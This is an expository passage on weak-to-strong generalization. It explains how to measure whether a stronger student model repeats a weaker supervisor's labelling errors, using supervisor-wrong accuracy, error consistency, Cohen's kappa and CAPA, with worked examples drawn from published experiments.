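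Part of the reason is that models may favour certain answer positions. If two models each choose A for 60% of their wrong answers and split the rest evenly between B and C, they will match 44% of the time by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by shuffling the models' wrong answers across the items both got wrong. The shuffle keeps the number of times each model chose each letter but breaks the link to particular questions, so the match rate after shuffling is a fairer baseline.

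Shuffling does not account for a question with one especially tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by checking how often other models that miss the same question choose the same wrong answer. A weak-to-strong evaluator could do the same with models that never saw the weak labels. The paper also records unreadable answers separately, which is worth copying because a scoring program might otherwise count two blank or garbled outputs as matching wrong answers.

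### Using the student's probabilities

Counting answers discards the student's confidence. To keep it, the evaluator can average, over the supervisor-wrong items, the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's wrong answer. This average replaces s_W, which equals 1 − a_W in a two-class task.

The average probability a student gives the supervisor's wrong answers can reveal a drift towards the supervisor before any of the student's answers change. Suppose that in a two-class task, one student gives the wrong answer a probability of 45% on each of ten items, while another gives it 5%. Both have corrected all ten errors, so the counts are the same, but a little more training on the weak labels could easily lead the first student to repeat the errors.

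Goel and colleagues use a related measure of agreement on the whole test set. For each item, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each possible answer and add the products. This gives the chance that the models would choose the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The calculation needs no reference labels, but it combines agreement on correct answers with agreement on wrong ones, so it cannot replace the average over the supervisor-wrong subset.

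The average probability also depends on how confident the student is overall. Training with the confidence loss might lower the first student's 45% to 5% without changing any of its answers. The lower average would look like less imitation, even though the student made the same errors. Reporting the count beside the average lets readers see when this happens.

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement with cross-entropy, which uses the negative logarithm of the student's probability instead of the probability itself, and so gives very small probabilities much more weight. A student that gives the supervisor's wrong answer a 1% probability scores 4.6 on that item, and one that gives it 0.1% scores 6.9. Both probabilities are close to zero, so a few such items can change the average cross-entropy noticeably while hardly affecting the average probability.

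In chess, the student writes its move as text, and its output shows only the move it chose. To use the probability version, the evaluator has to feed the student the supervisor's wrong move and multiply the probabilities the student gives to each token of that move.

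## What published experiments found on supervisor-wrong items

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how often students repeat their supervisors' errors on text tasks and reward modelling. Several later papers on better training methods give only overall accuracy or PGR. Those figures still limit the possible values of a_W, fairly tightly in one case.

### Agreement with the supervisor

Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, students agreed with their supervisors on a large share of test items, often noticeably larger than the supervisor's own accuracy. This held on text tasks, chess and reward modelling, and at every model size. On the two-class tasks, a student whose agreement rate was above its supervisor's accuracy made more than half of its mistakes on items the supervisor also got wrong. If the student was also more accurate than its supervisor, as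 almost all the students were, it corrected more of the supervisor's mistakes than it made new ones.

They then calculated agreement separately for the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong. On a two-class task, agreement is a_R on the first set and 1 − a_W on the second. They graphed the results and described the trends but gave no table of values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

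Larger students agreed less with the supervisor, especially on the items the supervisor got wrong, so a_W rose with student size. The trend also appeared when the researchers measured agreement with cross-entropy. They found this surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit the weak labels and is trained to do so.

The paper is unclear about how the stopping point for training was chosen. It says in one place that these students trained without early stopping, and in another that training on the text tasks was stopped based on accuracy on the weak labels. Stopping that way favours versions of the student that agree with the supervisor, so it is unlikely to explain why agreement fell.

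Their explanation is that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is little fine-tuning data. They compare this with earlier work on distillation, where a model trained to reproduce another's outputs often fits them less closely than its capacity would allow. But a larger student would also get more of these items right if it had never seen a weak label. Goel and colleagues later used 12 other pairs of models to examine how much student and supervisor had in common before training.

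Burns and colleagues plotted the same graphs for reward modelling and saw similar trends. The students gained little accuracy, with PGR almost never above 20%, so the drop in agreement may have come from new errors as well as corrections. In a two-class task, every extra disagreement with the supervisor is one or the other. For example, if agreement falls by 6 percentage points from one student to a larger one while accuracy rises by only 1, corrections have grown by 3.5 points and new errors by 2.5. The larger student then has a higher a_W but a lower a_R.

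For chess they reported only overall agreement, which again fell as students grew. With the smallest supervisors, the students' accuracy stayed roughly flat, so a_W rose relative to s_W, the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats. The larger students may have corrected more of the supervisor's errors or played different wrong moves, and the overall figures are consistent with both.

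In another chess result, fine-tuning with a much weaker supervisor sometimes left a large student less accurate than it had been before. The models had seen chess games during pretraining, so they could already predict moves. The puzzles were no harder than before, so the fine-tuning must have caused the drop. It is still unknown whether the supervisor had also missed the puzzles that the student newly missed.

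### Accuracy during training

Burns and colleagues' other evidence of imitation is that accuracy rose and then fell during training when the student was much larger than its supervisor. When the two were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises individual training items, usually after seeing them many times. The reward-modelling students' accuracy could begin to fall before they had seen any item twice, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the decline. More likely, the students learned regular patterns in the supervisor's errors and applied them to new items.

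Stopping training at the best point, which requires reference labels to find, added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the text tasks. Using the weak labels to choose when to stop added only about 5 points on the text tasks.

The gains from picking the best checkpoint (saved version of the student) are probably slightly overstated, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Test accuracy varies a little between checkpoints, so the highest score partly reflects luck. Averaging over many students does not remove this bias, because the bias raises every result.

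They also tracked agreement during training on three datasets. With labels from a real weak model, students often went through a period of useful learning and then a period of fitting the supervisor's errors. (With errors that the experimenters had planted, the pattern depended on the kind of error.)

Agreement with the supervisor can rise because the student copies more of the supervisor's errors or because it gives more of the supervisor's correct answers. Plotting accuracy next to agreement resolves this on a two-class task, because if accuracy falls while agreement rises, the student's accuracy on supervisor-wrong items (a_W) must be falling.

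*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same sequence in a mathematical analysis of a simple image network that learns from the labels of an even simpler one. When data was plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but training for too long could then make it worse. When data was scarce, the student fitted the weak labels closely, and the amount of data determined whether this did harm.

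### The auxiliary confidence loss

If students learn the task first and the supervisor's errors later, one remedy is to give the student's own predictions more weight as training goes on. The auxiliary confidence loss does this. Burns and colleagues calculate it as follows for a two-class task:

1. The student gives each item in a batch a probability, f(x), of belonging to the positive class.
2. A threshold, t, divides the batch in half. Items above it count as 1 and the rest as 0. These are the student's hardened predictions, f̂(x).
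3. The loss compares f(x) with the weak label, f_w(x), and separately with the hardened prediction. Both comparisons use cross-entropy (CE), and a weight, α, sets the balance between them.
4. The weight starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training. It stops at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The formula is

L = (1 − α)·CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α·CE(f(x), f̂(x))

This is the same as training the student towards a single blended target, (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂(x).

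Suppose the supervisor gives a negative review a 70% probability of being positive, while the student gives it 20%, which hardens to 0. At the start of training the target is the weak label, 70%, which pulls the student towards the wrong answer. When α reaches 0.5 the target is 35%, and at 0.75 it is 17.5%. Once the target is below 50%, the student can fit it perfectly and still call the review negative.

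The target for this review drops below 50% when α passes 0.29. If the supervisor had been 95% confident, α would have to pass 0.47. For the largest students, α reaches these values after roughly 8% and 13% of training. A confident supervisor error can therefore influence the student's answer for longer before the student's own prediction outweighs it.

The loss works the same way when the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, so it can also preserve the student's mistakes. It helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree, which is one reason to let the student learn from the weak labels for a while first.

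On the text tasks, the confidence loss reduced agreement significantly, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors, so a_W rose and a_R changed less. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so a_W was above 50%. Burns and colleagues single out these cases, which implies that most students repeated at least half of their supervisors' errors even with the confidence loss.

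The effect on PGR was largest when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, where median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, for example, that change would raise student accuracy from 75% to 86%. If a_R stayed at 90%, a_W would have to rise from 40% to 77%. Even if a_R rose to 100%, a_W would have to reach 53%.

The confidence loss also reduced the damage late in training. On text tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, using the reference labels instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

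It made smaller students slightly worse, helped little when student and supervisor were close in size, and failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even when they trained on reference labels.

The confidence loss helped little when the supervisor was very easy to copy. In the experiment that added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, average PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks. This is probably because students learned to copy the verdict almost immediately, so the loss reinforced the supervisor's answers when it reinforced the students' own predictions.

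When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students agreed with the supervisor less, especially early in training, but their performance did not improve. An evaluator who reported only the lower agreement would have mistaken this for an improvement.

### Replication with open models

When EleutherAI repeated the text experiments with Qwen and Llama models, PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to be informative, so the basic result does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

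The confidence loss had weaker support. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests of the size of the gains gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The win count alone looks stronger, since a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 throws only about 1.3% of the time. The test results were weaker because they also depend on the size of each gain or drop, and some drops were large compared with the typical gain.

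EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's graphs and found that the confidence loss had little effect there either, so its result does not clearly contradict the original one. The estimate relies on a guess about GPT-4's size, but the original gains were concentrated among much larger students.

Its other attempts to reduce the influence of wrong labels mostly failed:

- A trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
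- A simple classifier, trained on the student's internal activations, identified the 10% of weak labels that it disagreed with most. Removing those items gave worse results than plain training on many datasets.
- The same kind of classifier replaced the weak labels with its own predictions. This also did worse on many datasets, although it occasionally helped.
- The student trained only on items about which it was still uncertain, which was not convincingly better than training on everything.

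EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It published ROC AUC and PGR scores without splitting them by whether the weak label was correct, so we can't tell whether the failed methods left a_W unchanged or raised it at the expense of a_R. These outcomes would call for different responses, because in the first case the method didn't address the supervisor's errors at all, while in the second it addressed them too indiscriminately.

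### Filtering out unreliable labels

A more direct approach is to remove wrong weak labels before training the student. The simplest filter keeps only the labels with the highest supervisor confidence. Burns and colleagues tried this with the most confident 5% to 20% of items in each class. It helped when the weak labels were very poor, with around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

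Wrong labels tend to be on hard questions. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, warn that removing incorrect labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Their two-stage method tries to improve both the labels and the questions. On two maths benchmarks, it raised PGR considerably, up to 100% for some models.

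A chess experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the same problem even when all the labels are correct. They trained models on easy puzzles. Average accuracy improved over the untrained models, but accuracy on the hardest puzzles stayed about the same or fell slightly. The test items that a supervisor gets wrong are also likely to be among the harder ones, so a filter that leaves mostly easy training items could raise overall accuracy with little improvement in a_W.

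#### Replacing labels when the student knows the answer

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) ignore the supervisor on questions the student can probably answer by itself. They train a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question, using a separate set of science questions with reference labels for checking the student's answers.

If the classifier scores a question above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

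The paper gives overall accuracy and PGR but not a_W, though a minimum a_W can be calculated from the overall accuracies. If a student made no new errors, its whole lead over the supervisor would come from corrections, and a_W would be (a − w)/(1 − w). Any new errors would require more corrections to reach the same accuracy, so a_W cannot be lower than this. The table shows accuracy when GPT-2 supervises a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the minimum a_W in brackets.

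| | SciQ (science questions) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (commonsense reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Plain training | 77.9% (37%) | 65.9% (3%) | 72.0% (15%) |
| Confidence loss | 82.2% (50%) | 62.2% (0%) | 73.4% (19%) |
| Selective method | 83.3% (53%) | 68.6% (11%) | 75.1% (24%) |
| Ceiling model | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On SciQ, the selective method's student must have corrected at least 53% of the supervisor's errors, and the plainly trained student at least 37%. This does not prove that the selective method's student corrected more, because the plain student would also reach 53% if it got wrong about 8% of the items that the supervisor got right. The maximum a_W is 100% for every student on all three datasets.

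On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss scored below its supervisor's 64.9%. Imitation alone cannot explain this, because a perfect copy would have matched the supervisor's score. The student must have introduced more errors than it corrected. When a more capable Qwen model replaced GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss scored 82.5% on BoolQ, against 80.9% for plain training. In the original OpenAI experiments, the loss worked best with the weakest supervisors, so the size of the capability gap between supervisor and student does not reliably predict whether the loss will help.

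For this method, it would help to report a_W separately for test questions scoring above and below 0.8. The student never saw the weak labels for training questions that scored above 0.8. If it still gave the supervisor's wrong answers on test questions above that score, it probably had the same tendency before training or picked it up from the lower-scoring questions.

#### Predicting which labels are correct

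Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, try to detect the supervisor's errors from its internal activations. They use a small neural network to estimate the probability that an answer is correct from the activations as the supervisor finishes it. They train this network on a dataset with reference labels, then use it to score the weak labels for the student's training data and keep only the items with the highest scores.

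The filter was accurate in most settings. About 98% of the labels it kept were correct on general-knowledge questions and 95% on chess puzzles, but only 69% were correct on a set of harder maths problems.

The test results are again overall accuracy, but the chess results narrow the range of a_W much more than the previous table does. The supervisor, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, so the supervisor-wrong subset makes up 93.1% of the test and overall accuracy is almost equal to a_W. For a given overall accuracy, a_W is lowest if the student solved every puzzle the supervisor solved, and highest if it solved none of them. If the supervisor and student took the same test, the student with 14 billion parameters has the following ranges.

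| Training labels | Overall accuracy | Possible range of a_W |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 38.1% | 33.5% to 40.9% |
| Filtered weak labels | 44.1% | 40.0% to 47.4% |
| Reference labels, same number of items | 39.9% | 35.4% to 42.9% |

The first two ranges barely overlap, so filtering almost certainly raised a_W here. A very weak supervisor makes a_W easier to estimate, because the range is never wider than w/(1 − w), or about 7 percentage points here. But the totals barely constrain a_R, which depends on only 6.9% of the puzzles, and we can't tell from them how often the student repeated the supervisor's particular wrong move.

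Filtering worked less well with the OLMo 2 models. The supervisor solved 28.5% of the puzzles, and the largest student solved 41.5% when trained on filtered labels and 54.5% when trained on reference labels. A more accurate supervisor did not make this gap easier to close.

The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, so some of its benefit might have come from easier training items rather than more accurate labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this by choosing weak labels at random from puzzles with the same mix of difficulty. For the student with 1.7 billion parameters, matching the difficulty accounted for most of the gain. Random selection gave 22.1%, random selection with matched difficulty 24.8%, and the filter 25.4%. For the largest student, easier puzzles do not explain why the filter helped, because the matched selection scored 35.9%, slightly below the 38.1% for ordinary random selection.

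One experiment examined label errors directly, but in the training data. Just under 5% of the filtered chess labels differed from the reference move. Replacing these labels with the reference moves made students slightly less accurate at all four sizes, with the largest student falling from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine rated many of the supposedly wrong moves as strong alternatives.

Before training, the largest student scored 79.4% on the general-knowledge questions and its supervisor scored 52.6%, so the student must already have been right on at least 57% of the questions the supervisor got wrong. That minimum rose to 70% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and to 73% after training on filtered labels. A high a_W at the end of such an experiment is therefore due in large part to what the student knew before training.

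### Weighting several supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) decide which supervisors to trust, rather than which items, as in filtering. Their supervisors have to label unfamiliar data, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations.

Plain weak-to-strong training often failed under these conditions. On 11 of 19 versions of an image dataset, each with a different kind of distortion, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. As with the confidence loss on BoolQ, these students must have made more new errors than corrections. Some may still have had a fairly high a_W.

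The RAVEN method trains the student on a weighted combination of several supervisors' predictions. At first, all the supervisors have equal weight, and the student trains only on items on which they agree. It then trains on all the items, while the weights shift to bring the combined label closer to the student's current prediction. The first stage matters because an untrained student might otherwise give most of the weight to whichever supervisor shared its initial guesses.

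The most accurate supervisor usually received the largest weight, even though no reference labels influence the weights. On the wildlife photographs, a single supervisor scored 43.8% and a plainly trained student scored 46.8%. A student trained with RAVEN and three supervisors reached 52.8%, far below the ceiling of 94.8%.

Jeon and colleagues report accuracy and PGR for classification. For text generation, they report the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the student's answer. They do not split the results by whether the combined label was correct. Adding the split would require saving the final weights used to combine the supervisors' predictions and applying them to the test items. Because these weights change during training, the final combination might no longer make some of the errors that the student learned from early on. Saving the weights at several checkpoints would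 show how much the set of wrongly labelled items had changed.

Some methods group weak labels in ways that resemble this split but measure something else. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge individual steps in reasoning about biology, where expert labels for each step are too expensive to collect. It sorts the weak labels into four groups by whether several automatic judges agree about a step and whether they tend to agree about similar steps. It then balances the groups in the training data and can leave out labels from the less useful ones.

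Agreement among judges is a reasonable guide to reliability, but judges can agree on a wrong label. If they all make the same mistake on a family of similar steps, those labels go into the most trusted group. Results broken down by these four groups would therefore not give a_W, which still requires reference labels for at least a sample of the steps.

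## Error-consistency statistics for student and supervisor

The overlap between a student and its supervisor is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. It can be large simply because both are usually right. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, an overlap of 82%. Athreya and Malladi (2026) point out in *More Accurate, Less Human* that the overlap is 90.5% at 95% accuracy. At 50% accuracy it is only 50%. So if the supervisor is right more than half the time, the most accurate students tend to look the most imitative when measured by raw overlap. Error consistency corrects for this by subtracting the overlap that the two accuracies would produce by chance.

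### Observed and expected overlap

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare how people and neural networks recognise objects in images. The calculation uses only whether each model was right on each item. For a supervisor and a student, it has three steps:

1. The observed overlap is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong: c_obs = w·a_R + (1 − w)·(1 − a_W).
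2. The expected overlap is what two models with the same accuracies and independent errors would have: c_exp = w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − a).
3. Error consistency is the excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess: κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The last formula is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort items into categories. Here the categories are "right" and "wrong". A kappa of 1 means the two models make errors on exactly the same items, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less.

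Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of items, and the student is right on 90% of those and on 30% of the rest. On 1,000 items, both are right on 540 and both are wrong on 280, so the observed overlap is 82%. The student's overall accuracy is 66%, which makes the expected overlap 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.34, or 53.2%. Kappa is then (82 − 53.2)/(100 − 53.2), or about 0.62. The two unrelated models with 90% accuracy also have an overlap of 82%, but their kappa is 0.

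Kappa can also be written in terms of the student's accuracy on the two subsets. Subtracting the expected overlap from the observed overlap gives

c_obs − c_exp = w·(a_R − a) + (1 − w)·(a − a_W)

Overall accuracy, a, is the weighted average of a_R and a_W, so a_R − a equals (1 − w)(a_R − a_W), and a − a_W equals w(a_R − a_W). Substituting these gives

κ = 2w(1 − w)(a_R − a_W) / [w(1 − a) + a(1 − w)]

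The denominator is how often exactly one of two independent models with these accuracies would be right. The formula holds for any number of possible answers. Kappa is zero when the student is equally accurate on the items the supervisor labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly, and positive when the student is more accurate on the correctly labelled items.

The two students in the earlier example both had 78.5% accuracy and a supervisor with 70% accuracy, but kappa is 0.60 for student A and 0.24 for student B. A lower kappa is not necessarily better. Reversing 40% of the answers on which student A matched its supervisor would lower kappa to −0.06, but it would also cut the student's accuracy to 59.1%.

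### Kappa as a copying rate

It is hard to say what a kappa of 0.60 means in practice. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer an interpretation based on a simple model of copying. For each item, the second classifier copies the first one's response with probability p_copy. Otherwise it responds at random, with fixed probabilities that do not depend on the item. They prove two results:

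- If the two classifiers have equal accuracies, kappa equals p_copy.
- If their accuracies differ, kappa equals p_copy multiplied by a mismatch factor, f.

In error consistency, a "response" means being right or wrong. For a student copying its supervisor, the mismatch factor is

f = 2w(1 − w) / [w(1 − a) + a(1 − w)]

This is the formula for kappa without the term a_R − a_W, so p_copy must equal a_R − a_W, whatever the supervisor's accuracy. They are equal because copying makes the student right on items the supervisor labelled correctly and wrong on items the supervisor labelled wrongly. On items it does not copy, the student is equally accurate in both subsets, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from copying.

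Student A has a p_copy of 95% − 40%, or 55%. On the items it does not copy, it must be right about 89% of the time to produce its observed scores. Student B has a p_copy of about 22% and is right about 81% of the time on the rest. In this model, the two students reach the same overall accuracy because student A copies far more often but is more accurate when it answers independently.

#### Equal numbers of right and wrong items

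Kappa depends on the supervisor's accuracy as well as on how the student behaves in each subset. The table shows kappa for a student with a_R fixed at 90% and a_W fixed at 30%.

| Supervisor accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.34 |

The students in the last two rows repeat the same share of their supervisors' errors, but the one with the more accurate supervisor has a lower kappa. A reader comparing only the kappas might wrongly conclude that this student imitates its supervisor less.

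When the supervisor is right on exactly half of the test items, f is 1 and kappa is a_R − a_W. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that experiments comparing neural networks with people use images that people get right about half the time.

A weak-to-strong evaluator can get the same balance by sampling from the existing test set. In the example with students A and B, this would mean keeping all 300 supervisor-wrong items and drawing 300 of the 700 supervisor-right items at random. Student A would be right on about 285 of the supervisor-right items and 120 of the supervisor-wrong items, giving a kappa of about 0.55. The draw has to be random because choosing harder or easier items would change a_R.

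Calculating a_R − a_W from the full test set is simpler and gives the same result on average without discarding 400 items. This difference is also easier to compare across supervisors than kappa. It should appear next to a_R and a_W, since a student scoring 95% and 40% has the same difference as one scoring 60% and 5%.

#### Why this is not evidence of copying

In these results, "copying" describes a statistical pattern, and a high p_copy does not show that the student learned its errors from the weak labels.

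If we reverse the roles, treating student A as the source and the supervisor as the copier, p_copy is 68% instead of 55%. But the supervisor finished training before student A began learning from its labels, so it could not have copied from the student.

High kappas also occur between models that never learned from each other. Geirhos and colleagues compared standard image-recognition networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs. If their accuracies were equal, then under the copying model one would have copied 79% of its responses from the other.

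Athreya and Malladi interpret kappa as a measure of whether two observers find the same items difficult. They show that kappa equals twice the covariance between the observers' correctness, divided by 1 − c_exp. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and a difficult item can make both observers more likely to be wrong.

For example, suppose half of the test items are easy and half are hard. The supervisor is right on 95% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones, while the student is right on 98% and 60%. Within each half their errors are independent, so the student is not copying the supervisor's errors. Over the whole test, kappa is still about 0.25, slightly higher than student B's. Separating copying from difficulty requires comparing the student with models that never saw the weak labels.

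Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to share a strategy, because different methods can produce the same output. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, use different procedures to put a list in the same order.

### Kappa is zero inside the supervisor-wrong subset

The supervisor-wrong subset contains the items of interest, but kappa calculated on that subset alone is always zero, however many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats.

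Within the subset, the supervisor's accuracy is 0, so the observed overlap is the student's error rate, 1 − a_W. The expected overlap is also 1 − a_W, so the numerator of kappa, which is the difference between the two, is 0. Klein and colleagues prove more generally that kappa is zero whenever one classifier is always right or always wrong. The exception is when both classifiers are always right or both are always wrong, because the formula then divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

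Kappa has to be computed on a set that includes items the supervisor labelled correctly. On the wrongly labelled items alone, kappa is zero whether the student repeats 95% or 5% of the supervisor's errors. This mistake is easy to miss because software will return an ordinary-looking 0, which normally suggests that two models' errors are independent. The statistic for the wrongly labelled items alone is a_W.

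The same problem can appear when an evaluator breaks results down by topic. A supervisor with 95% accuracy has about a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 items. If an evaluator averaged kappa over many 20-item topics, more than a third of the topics would typically contribute a zero or an undefined value, whatever the student had learned. Pooling the items before calculating kappa avoids most of these cases. Klein and colleagues found a related downward bias when they resampled small test sets to obtain confidence intervals.

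### Unequal accuracies limit kappa

Two models can have a kappa of 1 only if they make the same number of errors. If one is more accurate, some items must be right for one and wrong for the other, so the overlap can be no more than 1 − |a − w|. When the student is at least as accurate as its supervisor, this gives a maximum of

κ_max = 2w(1 − a) / [w(1 − a) + a(1 − w)]

With a supervisor that is 60% accurate, the maximum error consistency is 1 for a student with the same accuracy. It falls to 0.78 for a student with 70% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 80% and 0.29 for one with 90%.

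For the student with 90% accuracy, kappa is highest when all the student's errors are on items the supervisor also got wrong. Even then, kappa is only 0.29, because the student corrected 75% of the supervisor's errors. The low value does not mean that their errors are mostly unrelated.

This limit on kappa affects almost every successful weak-to-strong experiment, because the student is meant to become more accurate than its supervisor. In the chess experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the supervisor solved 6.9% of the puzzles, and the largest student trained on filtered labels solved 44.1%. If both were tested on the same puzzles, kappa could not have exceeded 0.17.

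Geirhos and colleagues also derive limits, using only the expected overlap. When c_exp is at least 50%, these are

(√(2c_exp − 1) − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) ≤ κ ≤ 1

When c_exp is at most 50%, they are

−c_exp / (1 − c_exp) ≤ κ ≤ (1 − √(1 − 2c_exp) − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

These limits are correct but can be loose, because many pairs of accuracies have the same expected overlap. For students A and B, they allow values from about −0.35 to 1. Using the actual accuracies of 70% and 78.5% narrows the range to between −0.33 and 0.78, which is more useful for judging student A's value of 0.60.

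Differences in accuracy have also complicated comparisons between people and neural networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low error consistency in earlier comparisons to large accuracy differences. These differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Klein and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark of 52 vision models and still found that people's errors were more consistent with other people's than with the models'.

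Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy and kappa can vary independently. They compared 45 vision models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. The people's kappa with one another averaged 0.49, and 30 of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people had a lower kappa with them than that. They conclude that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it makes errors where people do. But accuracy limits how high kappa can be. For example, the kappa between a person with 72% accuracy and a model with 95% can be no higher than 0.24. Some of the shortfall in kappa for the most accurate models may therefore be unavoidable.

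An evaluator should report w, a and the maximum kappa alongside kappa. Two students are easiest to compare when they have the same supervisor and similar accuracies, as students A and B do.

### Different wrong answers count as consistent

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer was right. On a task with more than two possible answers, two models can give different wrong answers to an item, and the item will still count as consistent.

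*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two image classifiers with almost the same accuracy. One mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes bears for books. If both are wrong on the same pictures of bears, those pictures raise their error consistency even though the two mistakes have little in common.

Two students can have the same error consistency even if one repeats the supervisor's wrong answers much more often. In the earlier four-choice example, each student corrected 120 of the supervisor's 300 errors, but one repeated the supervisor's wrong answer 120 times and the other only 40 times. If both also correctly answered 665 of the 700 items the supervisor labelled correctly, each would have an error consistency of 0.60.

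Cohen's kappa calculated on the answers themselves, as many statistics packages do by default, can be high even when two models' errors are unrelated. It estimates chance agreement from how often each model chooses each answer, not from the models' accuracies. Suppose the correct answers to a four-choice test are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 81% of questions, but the chance agreement used in the formula would be 25%, so kappa would be 0.75 while their error consistency would be 0.

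Goel and colleagues similarly object that the letters in a multiple-choice test are not real categories, because anyone can reorder the options. A paper that reports "Cohen's kappa" should therefore state whether it calculated kappa from the answers themselves or only from whether they were right.

### CAPA

Goel and colleagues developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to distinguish between different mistakes and account for confidence. CAPA has the same form as error consistency but replaces both the observed overlap and the overlap expected by chance. They used it in several comparisons, including their own weak-to-strong experiment.

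The observed agreement, c_obs^p, is the probability-based agreement defined earlier. It is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each draws an answer at random from its own answer probabilities, averaged over all items.

The expected agreement uses p̄, the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer. It assumes that two independent models always give the correct answer this average probability and divide the rest equally among the wrong answers. With p̄₁ for the supervisor, p̄₂ for the student and k possible answers to every question, this gives

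c_exp^p = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

If the number of options varies, the average of 1/(k − 1) over all questions replaces that fraction. CAPA is then

κ_p = (c_obs^p − c_exp^p) / (1 − c_exp^p)

CAPA can also be calculated from hard answers, by giving each model's chosen answer a probability of 1 and the others 0. On a two-class task, this version equals error consistency. On the four-choice test, it is 0.50 for the student that repeated 120 wrong answers and 0.31 for the one that repeated 40.

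#### The effect of confidence

Goel and colleagues illustrate the probability version with two models that answer two binary questions, where the correct answers are A and then B. One model assigns A a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the other assigns it 70% and 60%. Both models choose A each time, so both are right on the first question and wrong on the second. Their error consistency is therefore 1, but their CAPA is only 0.21. Goel and colleagues present this as a case where error consistency overestimates similarity.

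However, CAPA can be low even when the models are identical. If two identical models answer every two-choice question with 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time, their error consistency is 1 but their CAPA is only 0.26, because answers drawn at random from the same uncertain probabilities will often differ. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA stays below 1 unless the models are completely certain.

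A change in confidence can shift CAPA, just as it shifts the average probability on supervisor-wrong items. If training with the confidence loss made one of the two identical models completely certain of the answers it already gave, CAPA would rise from 0.26 to 0.49, while CAPA computed from hard answers would stay at 1.

#### Chance agreement on wrong answers

For free-response tasks, Goel and colleagues recommend using hard answers and assuming that two independent models never write the same wrong answer. The expected agreement is then the product of their accuracies. In chess, the models also write their moves as text, but a position has a limited number of legal moves, and often only a few plausible ones, so two unrelated models will sometimes choose the same bad move. If an evaluator applied the recommendation to chess, CAPA would count those matches as agreement beyond chance.

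A milder version of this problem affects multiple-choice tests. CAPA assumes that independent models are equally likely to choose any wrong option, but real questions often have one wrong answer that is much more plausible than the others. CAPA will then be above zero for two models merely because both tend to choose that answer.

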